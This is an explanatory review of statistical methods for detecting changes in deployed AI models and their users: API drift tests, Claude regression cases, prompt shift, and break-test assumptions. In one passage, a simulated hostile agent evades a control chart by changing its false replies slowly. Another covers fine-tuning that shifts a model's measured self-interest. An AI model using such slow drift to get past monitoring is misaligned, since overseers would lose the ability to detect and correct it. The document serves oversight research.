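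In laboratory tests on 290 modified versions of five open models, the same statistic could detect a single step of further training. Its AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

The rule for commercial endpoints was much stricter. It reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its 100-value running mean. Nobody outside the providers knew when the models had changed, so the researchers could not tune the rule on known cases. They chose the high multiple to avoid false alarms on endpoints with noisy log probabilities, and the floor of 1.0 to filter out small shifts.

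The study made roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons. If $S$ followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms, and a threshold of five would have prevented nearly all of them. But successive values of $S$ share almost all their data, and 100 of them cover only about four days. A quiet spell can make the estimated standard deviation far too small, so an ordinary fluctuation looks enormous. That probably justifies a threshold well above five.

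The drawback is that the test misses some changes. In the example above, the probability of the most likely token fell from 61% to 41%, yet $S$ reached only half the floor. Short faults are also hard to detect, because $S$ rises gradually as new responses fill the later window. If a lasting change moves the log probabilities by 1.5 on average, $S$ crosses the floor after 16 hours, but if a fault of the same size lasts only six hours, $S$ stays below 0.4. A change spread over a month may never be large enough from one day to the next to detect. If the 100 values include the first hours of a change, those hours also inflate the standard deviation used to judge it.

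Even so, the rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of these appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in almost seven endpoint-years.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Judging by the providers, these models accounted for about three-quarters of the observation time, but they still changed about four times as often as closed models per unit of observation time. Several companies may serve the same open model, each with its own hardware and software, so downloadable parameters don't guarantee a stable service.

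No provider confirmed any change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. It is therefore unknown how many of the 37 alarms were false and how many changes the rule missed. At least one alarm probably had a trivial cause. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text.

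### Prompts on a knife edge

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the answer. The test runs the model at a low temperature, which makes its choice of tokens less random. At temperature zero, a model should always return its most likely token, so a small change in the model usually leaves the answer the same. But if a prompt leaves two tokens almost tied for most likely, even a tiny change in the model can change which one it returns.

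With two candidate tokens, a short calculation shows how much a tie helps. Let $d$ be the difference between their raw scores, $\tau$ the temperature and $p$ the probability of the first token. The information that one answer gives about a small change in $d$ is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the information is 25 for an exact tie and 0.0045 for a score difference of 1, so the tied prompt is more than 5,000 times as informative. As the temperature approaches zero, the information grows without limit for a tie and shrinks to zero for any other prompt.

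Finding such prompts takes only trial and error. The researchers sent each candidate three times and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. In laboratory tests, their method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while the best alternative that used only text cost $67 and reached 0.88.

They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending each endpoint up to five prompts, each three times a day. For each prompt they measured how far the day's answers differed from the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference answers were evenly split between two tokens and the day's answers were all one of those tokens, the difference was 0.5. They counted a change only if the average difference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This rule guards against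 chance, since three answers to an evenly split prompt will all match a quarter of the time, but it means that confirming a change takes at least four days.

Eight endpoints changed by this rule. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said that requests for one Mistral model had been redirected to a larger one. Two others may be related to another entry in the same changelog. Eight changes is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different samples of endpoints and different rules, and eight events are few, but the higher rate fits the suspicion that the threshold of 12 standard deviations missed many changes.

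### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

Operators usually care about whole answers, which vary far more than the probabilities of a first token. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, or about five to seven different answers per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.09, or two or three answers. At temperature 0.7, nearly every answer from either model was different. A monitor that counted changed wording would already be at its maximum at that setting, so a real change in the model could not raise it.

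Scores drawn from the answers are more stable, but they also drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which several chatbots were asked the same questions twice a day in autumn 2026. After 25 days, the average absolute change in a chatbot's scores was 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini and the Claude models, and 1.0 for Mistral, whose system had changed in the meantime. By comparison, those Gemini and Claude models mostly differed from other models on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

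Random variation in scores makes the average absolute difference greater than zero even if a chatbot hasn't changed. A stable chatbot whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points would show a "drift" of about 0.45. The experiment also took place in the weeks before the American midterm elections, which may have amplified the drift. A chatbot that can look up the news can get new information even when the prompt stays the same.

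Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compares a model with itself. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or declining to acquire more resources than a task needs. To measure the second tendency, which he calls self-interest, Kaplan wrote 30 questions, each with six paraphrases, and had each version of a model answer all of them twice. Another language model classified the answers. The two runs of one version should differ only by chance, and in 38 of 40 cases the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, as expected.

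Kaplan also states the smallest change that the test would detect with 80% power. For self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and about 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals of harmful requests, where the test used only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. A test that finds no change in refusals may therefore have missed a fall from 87% to 77%.

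He then fine-tuned the models on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and by 30 points with reasoning off. A fixed test that ran only in the default mode would have missed nearly all of this change.

Monitoring over time may not achieve the 3-point resolution, because the unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. Moving a model to another server could therefore look like a change in its disposition. The drift in these experiments also came from deliberately training two small models, not from updates to a commercial service.

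Earlier comparisons rarely stated their resolution. In the best-known one, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, but those were openly different releases. A 2026 study, which Kaplan also summarises, is more relevant to an operator. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

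### Faults that a fixed test can miss

Anthropic has published the dates of several changes that made its Claude models worse for some users. The 2025 cases in the table come from the company's status page, as quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the 2026 cases, which affected the programming agent Claude Code and related products.

| Change | Began | Ended | Days |
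|---|---|---|---|
| Bug affecting some Sonnet 4 requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Bug affecting some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests | 26 August 2025 | 5 September | 10 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

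These periods include repair time. Anthropic also deliberately lowered the reasoning effort and announced the change in the product, so those 34 days are how long the company took to reverse its decision.

The 2025 bugs at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Chauvin and colleagues note that the bugs affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If 16% of test prompts reach a faulty server, the daily average moves by only 16% of the fault's effect. To push the hourly log-probability statistic above 1.0, the affected responses would have to shift by more than 6, which changes a typical token's probability by a factor of about 500. An operator could detect such a fault more easily by counting unusual responses than by averaging all responses.

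None of the 2026 changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers send requests directly to the model, so no test run there could have detected them. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test would have had to start a task, wait and then resume it. Anthropic's staff also struggled to reproduce this bug because two unrelated internal changes hid it.

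The instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from, say, 80% to 77% of tasks solved, detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,900 independent tasks per version. Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number, but a small test suite could still easily miss the drop.

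Users' own records contained signs of the changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it acted towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim, but the symptoms it describes closely match hers. The share of edits that follow a file read would be a sensible series to monitor. However, Laurenzo did her audit after users had complained, so it doesn't show how soon a monitor would have raised an alarm.

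### When the users change

Real prompts also change while the model stays the same. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed about 175,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They compared these with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their data in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The table gives the share of conversations with each purpose at the start and end of the period studied.

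| Purpose | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% to 49.2% | 32.2% to 16.6% |
| Gathering information on a topic | 12.7% to 19.2% | 22.7% to 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% to 11.6% | 22.8% to 55.3% |

The Copilot shares changed gradually over six months, which does not fit the definition of a break well. With about 1,000 sampled conversations a day, chance moves the daily share of simple lookups by about 1.6 percentage points, while the underlying share fell by less than 0.1 points a day. Page's rule, with the settings used earlier for the lender, would raise an alarm after about three weeks, when the share had fallen by less than two points. If the operator reset the reference after each alarm, a new alarm would follow about every three weeks through the summer, and the log would show one slow trend as several breaks.

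Most of the trend came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. On the measures that changed, individual users changed about a third as much as the whole population. An operator could therefore monitor established users separately. If refusals rise overnight among these users, whose habits are usually stable, the service is more likely to be the cause than if refusals rise only among newcomers.

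Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 to measure how much such changes matter. They compared sets of prompts with MAUVE, a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for matching collections of text. Random samples scored 0.96. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and the similarity fell as the gap between the periods grew. Different groups of users scored 0.61, and different places only 0.05.

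The researchers then fine-tuned small models on one set of prompts, tested them on another, and compared their answers with those of models trained on data that matched the test prompts. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on prompts from a different group of users lost 88% and won 2%, although the shift between groups, as measured by MAUVE, was smaller than the shift over time. The size of a shift in the prompts was therefore a poor predictor of how much worse the answers became. Part of the difference between the two results comes from the study's design, because the two models in the comparisons over time shared much of their training data. The paper's headline figure of a "73% average loss" is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality.

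WildChat may also be unrepresentative of other services. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains unusually many heavy users and, in later months, large bursts of automated requests. The share of information-gathering conversations moved in opposite directions in the two datasets. There seems to be no comparable public evidence on how agents' tasks change over time. Laurenzo's logs record what one agent did, so they can't show whether people in general were giving agents different work.

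### Agents that learn from one another

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour while the model and the users stay the same. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five such agents, which asked one another questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that never updated their memories fell to about 20% accuracy on those 10, so the system needed to change to work well.

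To monitor the agents, Helm and colleagues regularly asked them the same questions and reduced all the answers at each step to a single value. A control chart raised an alarm if this value was more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the average of a reference period. Ordinary learning caused repeated false alarms when the reference period was fixed, but most of these disappeared when they used the latest 200 steps instead.

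Helm and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate once a lasting shift fills the whole window. A gradual change may never cause an alarm. If the monitored number rises by 0.005 standard deviations per step, it will never be more than about 0.5 standard deviations above the average of the latest 200 steps, even after it has risen by 4 in total.

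Helm and colleagues tested this with one hostile agent that began to give a fixed false reply in up to 75% of cases. When the agent made the change within 10 steps, the chart clearly detected it. When the change took 800 steps, the charted number stayed mostly within the limits, although the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. Adding up small deviations, as Page's rule does, doesn't solve this if the reference still moves. They conjecture that no monitor can ignore all legitimate learning and still catch every slow attack.

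All the evidence comes from simulation. The repeated trials used a simple formula in place of the language model to save money. The method also calculated each step's number from the complete run, including later steps that a live monitor would not yet have.

### The case for monitoring live traffic

Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor a deployed language model as a factory monitors a production line. They would record the prompt, response and any feedback from each interaction, such as a user's correction. They would then score each record on a property they care about, such as calibration, refusals or errors in one group of users, and apply a monitoring procedure such as Page's rule to the series of scores.

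Under Xie's proposal, an alarm could lead the operator to recalibrate the model, ask people to review its answers, switch to a fallback or suspend one feature. The operator might also have to suspend any earlier guarantee about the model's uncertainty until they had re-established it with data from the new conditions. Because each interaction can influence later ones, Xie would monitor for changes in how the score depends on the past, which is a harder statistical problem than detecting a shift in independent observations.

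Her article is a discussion paper with no field data. Practice seems to lag well behind the proposal. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) observes that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of a language model's output in production, beyond basic error rates and response times. Public trackers do apply sequential rules to commercial models. According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, the site runs a coding test every four hours and shorter probes every hour, and applies a variant of Page's rule separately to each of three test suites. Because the tests are fixed, they can't detect a change in what users ask.

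There seems to be no public study in which an operator ran a change-point monitor on live conversations with a language model and reported its detection delays, its false alarms and the confirmed causes of its alarms. The AI scribe experiment replayed stored notes around a known update, and Laurenzo examined her logs after the complaints. Providers are best placed to run such a study because they have both the traffic and the release dates. Anthropic, for example, could replay its logs around the five dated changes and measure how many days earlier a monitor would have raised an alarm.

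## Which assumptions hold for AI deployment data

Econometricians proved the guarantees of structural-break tests under assumptions meant for series such as quarterly output, with at most a few hundred observations and a handful of explanatory variables chosen by an economist. Logs from a deployed model often violate these assumptions, and some ways of correcting for this work much better than others.

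### Independent observations

Most of the lender's calculations treated the days as independent. In real logs, a news story or a holiday can affect several days in a row. The noise in an average then depends on the long-run variance, which Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, defines as

$$\sigma_{lrv}^2 = \sum_{h=-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_h)$$

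The long-run variance is the sum of the covariances of one day's noise with itself and with the noise of every other day. If the days are independent, only the $h = 0$ term remains, which is the ordinary variance. If each day's noise carries over half of the previous day's, the correlations with later days are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. The correlations with earlier days also add up to 1, so the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance. Sixty days then carry as much information about the mean as about 20 independent days.

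Requests on the same day are also correlated, since they share the same news and the same outages. If any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ requests count as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 1,000 requests count as about 91, and even a million count as fewer than 100. Logging one average per day mostly avoids this problem, because the shared noise then shows up in the variation between days. Smoothing the daily figures creates a new one. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, plots usage as averages over the previous 28 days. Sixty successive values of such an average draw on only 87 days of data, so a test that treated them as 60 separate observations would raise many false alarms.

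Econometric tests can allow for dependence if the analyst estimates the long-run variance well. The usual method sums the sample covariances over a limited number of lags, giving less weight to longer ones, where a lag is the number of days between two observations. Using too few lags underestimates the noise. In *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity*, Heinrichs and Mies (2026) simulated stable series of 100 observations in which each error carried over a little less than half of the previous one. A 5% test based on an estimated long-run variance gave false alarms in 35% of them. Its estimate came from blocks of only four observations, too short to capture most of the dependence. Better settings may not be enough. *Selfnormalization for relevant inference with supremum-type statistics* (2026) reports that even with ideal settings, false-alarm rates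 are often too high in small or strongly correlated samples.

Using too many lags can hide a real break. After a rise in the mean, the new days resemble one another and differ from the old ones, which looks like strong dependence. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, show that this kind of instability inflates the estimated covariance at every lag, so the total error grows with the number of lags. On day 220, with 20 days at the new level, the lender would overestimate the long-run variance by about 50% with 10 lags and 70% with 20 lags. The 50% overestimate would lower the Wald statistic by a third. A larger break inflates the estimate more and leads automatic rules to choose more lags, as *Robust change point tests by bounded transformations* (2019) explains, so the test can lose power as the break grows.

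Heinrichs uses an estimator from earlier work that compares the sums of neighbouring short blocks, so a single break affects only one or two of the comparisons. With six-day blocks, the lender's rise would inflate the estimate by at most about 5%. But short blocks miss longer-lasting dependence, as in the simulation with 35% false alarms.

Self-normalised tests avoid estimating the long-run variance. They divide the test statistic by another quantity from the same data that grows in proportion to the noise, so the unknown variance cancels out. The classic version assumes at most one break and noise of constant size. Heinrichs and Mies relax both assumptions. They use the running total of the series, which follows a straight line, apart from noise, as long as the mean is constant, and measure how much better the line fits when it may change at up to ten dates. The next table gives some of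 their results for correlated errors with constant variance. The mean shifted by two standard deviations in the single-break case, and rose by two, fell by one and rose by two again in the three-break case.

| Test | False alarms, 100 observations | Power, one break, 100 observations | Power, three breaks, 100 observations | Power, three breaks, 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated long-run variance | 35% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
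| Bootstrap | 9% | 95% | 6% | 39% |
| Classic self-normalised | 8% | 100% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Heinrichs and Mies | 0% | 84% | 26% | 99% |

Their test is very conservative, so it would probably miss a step as small as the lender's in a short series. In a stress test with almost all the noise at the end of the series, it gave false alarms in 95% of samples of 100 observations and 2.4% of samples of 500.

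Another repair, called pre-whitening, is to predict each day's value from the days before it and monitor the prediction errors. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) applies this to data from an aluminium smelter. Pre-whitening makes the observations nearly independent, but it can't restore the information lost to correlation. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the data becomes a shift of 0.58 standard deviations in the prediction errors after the first day. Each day then supplies a third as much information as an independent day would, so 60 days are equivalent to 20 independent ones.

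### Text and images as a single number

A regression test assumes that the analyst knows which few variables matter. An operator can formally satisfy this assumption by reducing each conversation to one number, such as whether the model refused, and testing for a change in its mean. The test is then valid, but it can detect only changes that affect that mean.

Suppose an operator represents each text by an embedding of 768 numbers with independent noise of equal size, and the texts shift by 0.8 standard deviations in one direction. If the old mean is known exactly, a test along the direction of the shift needs about 13 texts for 80% power. A test along a randomly chosen direction typically picks up only 1/28 of the shift and needs more than 9,000 texts. A test that uses all 768 numbers together needs about 160. Monitoring a single number is therefore the best choice if the operator knows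 the direction of the shift in advance, and a very poor choice otherwise.

The distance-based procedure of Boniece and colleagues doesn't require choosing a direction. It can also detect changes in covariance when the mean stays the same, as in a brain-scan study they cite. Its alarm doesn't describe the change, so an operator would still want to monitor a few interpretable series, such as refusals and response length, alongside the general one.

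### A stable reference period

Among the threats to a reference period, regular cycles are the easiest to handle. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) finds that Claude use follows the working week, with a spike in personal requests at weekends. People ask for sleep advice most often around 5 a.m. and for recipes around 6 p.m. In *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), students used the assistant most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays.

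Subtracting the reference period's average for each weekday removes a weekly cycle. Otto and Breitung removed it from the coronavirus counts by taking the change from seven days earlier, but this doubles the variance if the days are independent. A lasting step would also show up in these differences for only seven days, because after that both days in each comparison are at the new level.

Yearly cycles are harder to estimate because this takes more than a year of logs, and few AI products stay the same for that long. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), for example, reports that the number of questions peaks before exams and drops during the autumn break.

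Launches and advertising often coincide with seasonal changes in use. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers a week in February when the company also released Claude Opus 4.6. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations, and a Super Bowl campaign had brought in many new users. The fall was 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday and 5 points elsewhere, so the holidays probably account for about 7 points in the first group. The other 5 need a different explanation. Without this comparison, an operator who ran a break test might have attributed the fall to the new model. Operators can make such comparisons whenever an event affects only some users.

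Users also adapt to the model. People who get a refusal learn to rephrase, so the refusal rate can fall even if the model hasn't changed. Loan applicants may learn which answers raise their chances. Economists know this problem well from people's responses to policy changes, but a chatbot's users can adapt within days. Hicke and Tomlinson separated learning from turnover by grouping Bing Copilot users by their number of active days and comparing people who had joined at different times. An operator could compare this month's newcomers in their first week with last month's newcomers in theirs. Users' own practice with the product can't explain a difference between these groups, although newcomers may have picked up advice from other people.

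The operator's response to an alarm can also change the data. If the lender raises its standards, it approves different people and sees repayments only from them. It then needs a new reference period and can't test reliably until that period is long enough.

### One lasting break

Many changes in AI use are gradual. *AI in the Enterprise* reports that the share of M365 Copilot Chat requests to refine existing content rose from less than 22% to 28.5% over 114 days in the summer of 2025. A break test still has considerable power against such a trend, because a single step in the middle accounts for three-quarters of the variation in a straight line. But the estimated break date means little, since it would probably fall in late July simply because that is the middle of the period. Some newer tests handle trends worse. Heinrichs and Mies note that their test is not consistent against smooth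 changes, so more data may not help it detect them.

*Change point analysis in non-stationary processes* (2018) instead tests whether the mean ever moves more than a set distance from its starting value. This test makes sense for both trends and steps, and its result doesn't depend on finding a single break date.

Detecting brief episodes requires a method that allows the series to change back. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that allows any number of changes after the reference period. At each new observation, it compares the latest $h$ observations with the $h$ before them, for every $h$ such that both windows fit after the last detected change. A large enough difference marks the start of a new segment, and the procedure then ignores older monitoring data when it looks for the next change. It raises an alarm only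 if a segment's mean differs from the reference mean by more than a tolerance. This works for a fault that lasts for many observations, but one that affects only two daily averages leaves too little data for any test of averages to detect it, unless the fault is very large.

### Many monitors at once

Economists usually test one model or a few, but an operator may monitor 200 series, one for each combination of feature, language and user group. If nothing has changed and each series gets one test at the 5% level, there will be ten false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of no false alarms would be about 1 in 28,000.

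A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level among the tests. Boldea and Hall use it for a sequence of five tests. With 200 tests, each must meet a level of 0.025%, which raises the threshold for a standardised difference in means from 1.96 to 3.66. Detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations with 80% power then takes about 32 days instead of 13, given a very long reference period. This is a moderate delay for monitoring 200 times as many series, so this assumption is among the easier ones to repair.

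Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests also works when a test is repeated over time. Heinrichs simulated a monitor that repeated an uncorrected t-test about 160 times, and it gave false alarms in about 80% of stable runs. The correction kept false alarms rare, but in some cases it made the test less sensitive than Heinrichs's own procedure.

Correlation between series doesn't change the average of ten false alarms, but it makes them come in clusters. If all 200 monitors recorded almost the same thing, there would usually be no alarms and occasionally about 200 at once. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) similarly criticises the average run length for not limiting how much the number of false alarms varies. Its example is a hospital whose staff can't respond to many false alarms at once. Grouping series that usually move together would let an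 operator treat a cluster of alarms as one incident.

### Changes too small to matter

A busy AI service often has enough data to detect a trivial change, which an economist with 200 quarterly observations can rarely do. If a refusal rate rises from 2.00% to 2.05%, a test needs about 615,000 independent requests to detect the increase with 80% power, which may be less than a day's traffic. Correlation between requests raises that number but doesn't prevent detection. Heinrichs cites a study in which 91% of models degraded over time, so the hypothesis that nothing has changed will usually become false eventually.

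Tests for relevant change put a tolerance into the null hypothesis, as Dolin and colleagues' performance test does:

$$H_0: |\mu_t - \mu_0| \le \Delta$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the baseline, $\mu_t$ is the current mean and $\Delta$ is the largest change the operator will tolerate. Suppose a model's baseline accuracy is 95% and the tolerance is one percentage point. With 10,000 independent labelled cases, an ordinary 5% test rejects if the measured accuracy is below about 94.6%. A simple test for relevant change rejects only below 93.6%, which is the tolerated 94% minus an allowance for noise. If the true accuracy falls to 93%, the second test still detects the loss about 99% of the time.

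Bastian and colleagues show the difference with 50 hours of blood glucose readings from a volunteer with diabetes, whose insulin pump adjusted the dose automatically. Four standard monitors, including Fremdt's version of Page's procedure, raised an alarm before any reading had left the acceptable range of 4 to 12 mmol/L. The new procedure, with a tolerance of 4 mmol/L, raised none. The early alarms were partly due to the reference period, which covered one night without meals. The tolerance in this example was medically meaningful, but nobody knows how far an embedding can move before users suffer. For many series, *Relevant change points in high dimensional time series* (2017) gives each its own tolerance, so that a trivial change in one doesn't trigger the joint test.

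A drop in performance may not justify replacing a model. In a recession, even the best possible credit model may make more mistakes. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes testing whether the deployed decision is still good enough compared with the alternatives. Its method, RADAR, first infers from the original decision how its makers weighed competing goals. It then uses half of the recent data to find the best new decision and the other half to estimate how much better that decision would be. It raises an alarm only if the improvement exceeds a tolerance.

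They tested it on a simulated shop that divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, using product pictures as the data. In the harmless change, customers wanted different clothes but the same total amount of clothing. In the harmful change, a different division of the shelf space became better, although the cost of the old division hardly changed. The table shows how often each of three tests raised an alarm in 50 repetitions of the largest reported shifts.

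| What the test examined | Harmless change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the pictures | 100% | 66% |
| The cost of the current division | 6% | 4% |
| The gap to the best division (RADAR) | 6% | 68% |

Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. The ordinary monitor signalled a change at every check. RADAR first signalled in June 2016, before a separate study found that the workload had become 18% more uneven in 2017. The plan adopted in 2019 reduced that imbalance by 43%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one retrospective case, and RADAR doesn't yet control false alarms over repeated checks.

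The method also needs a formula for the loss from each possible decision, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have. A lender could write one for its approval threshold, but it would have to wait for defaults to check whether the formula still held.

### Failures too rare to count

All these tests need the event of interest to happen often enough to be counted. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of 10,000 interactions and the rate rises to 3 in 10,000. For an average run length of 10,000 checked interactions, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 71,000, which is impossible because a false alarm would come after 10,000 checks on average even without a change. The formula holds only for much longer run lengths. The operator could achieve a run length of 10,000 by sounding an alarm at every dangerous answer. After the rise, the first alarm would come after about 3,300 checks,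 but the operator couldn't tell it from a false alarm.

With a more useful average run length of 10 million, Page's rule tuned to exactly this rise would need about 45,000 checks to detect it. By then the model would have given 13 or 14 dangerous answers. A service that checks 10,000 answers a day would take four or five days, and a team that reads 100 a day would take well over a year.

Automatic checking can cover more answers, but its false flags can make a rise in dangerous answers harder to detect. Suppose the rate of dangerous answers rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000, and the checker catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. The rate of flags then rises from about 11 to 13 in 10,000, and each check provides less than a seventh as much information as it would without the false flags. Reviewing the flagged answers by hand would recover most of that information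 and require about a dozen reviews for every 10,000 checks.

If a single dangerous answer to an unfamiliar request could cause serious harm, even the fastest break test comes too late, because it needs a sample from after the shift. The operator would have to screen each request before the model answers it. A simple screen scores each request for strangeness and holds back any that scores higher than all 1,000 requests in a reference sample. This screen needs no waiting period, but it also holds back about one ordinary request in 1,000. At 100,000 requests a day, staff would have to review about 100 harmless ones. If ten requests a day were dangerous and the screen caught eight, about 7% of the requests it held back would be dangerous.

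Screening also misses dangerous requests that look ordinary, and it may miss a shift that makes every request slightly stranger, because very few requests may cross the threshold. A break test can detect such a shift by pooling thousands of scores. An operator who is concerned about both kinds of failure needs both methods, with the screening threshold set by how many requests staff can review.

### After the alarm

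Even a correct alarm about a change that matters doesn't identify the cause. The fixed test prompts described earlier can help distinguish a change in the service from a change in its users. Identifying faults in the data feed requires other evidence, such as records of which database joins failed and when each table was last updated.

Leest and colleagues use such records to estimate how much each fault harms a model. They copy the fault into older data with known labels, for example by blanking the same share of a column, and reweight the cases to resemble the current population. They then run the model on these data with and without the fault to estimate how much a repair would improve performance. In their tests on subscriber data with missing values, this approach estimated the current F1 score with an average error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone and 0.112 for assuming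 no change. The researchers had introduced the faults themselves and specified in the method's input which ones were present. With four faults at once, the estimates were worse when fewer of them were specified.

A simulated deployment ran for twelve weeks with five faults. In week 6, a failed join affected many customer profiles, but repairing it would have helped little, while a less noticeable error in the payment codes did more harm. In week 12, refreshing an outdated table would have lowered the F1 score. Ranking repairs by the size of the shift would therefore have wasted effort.

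The method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, which happened even without the planted faults. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, and nobody established why. The operator would have discovered the deterioration only when the labels arrived 37 days later.
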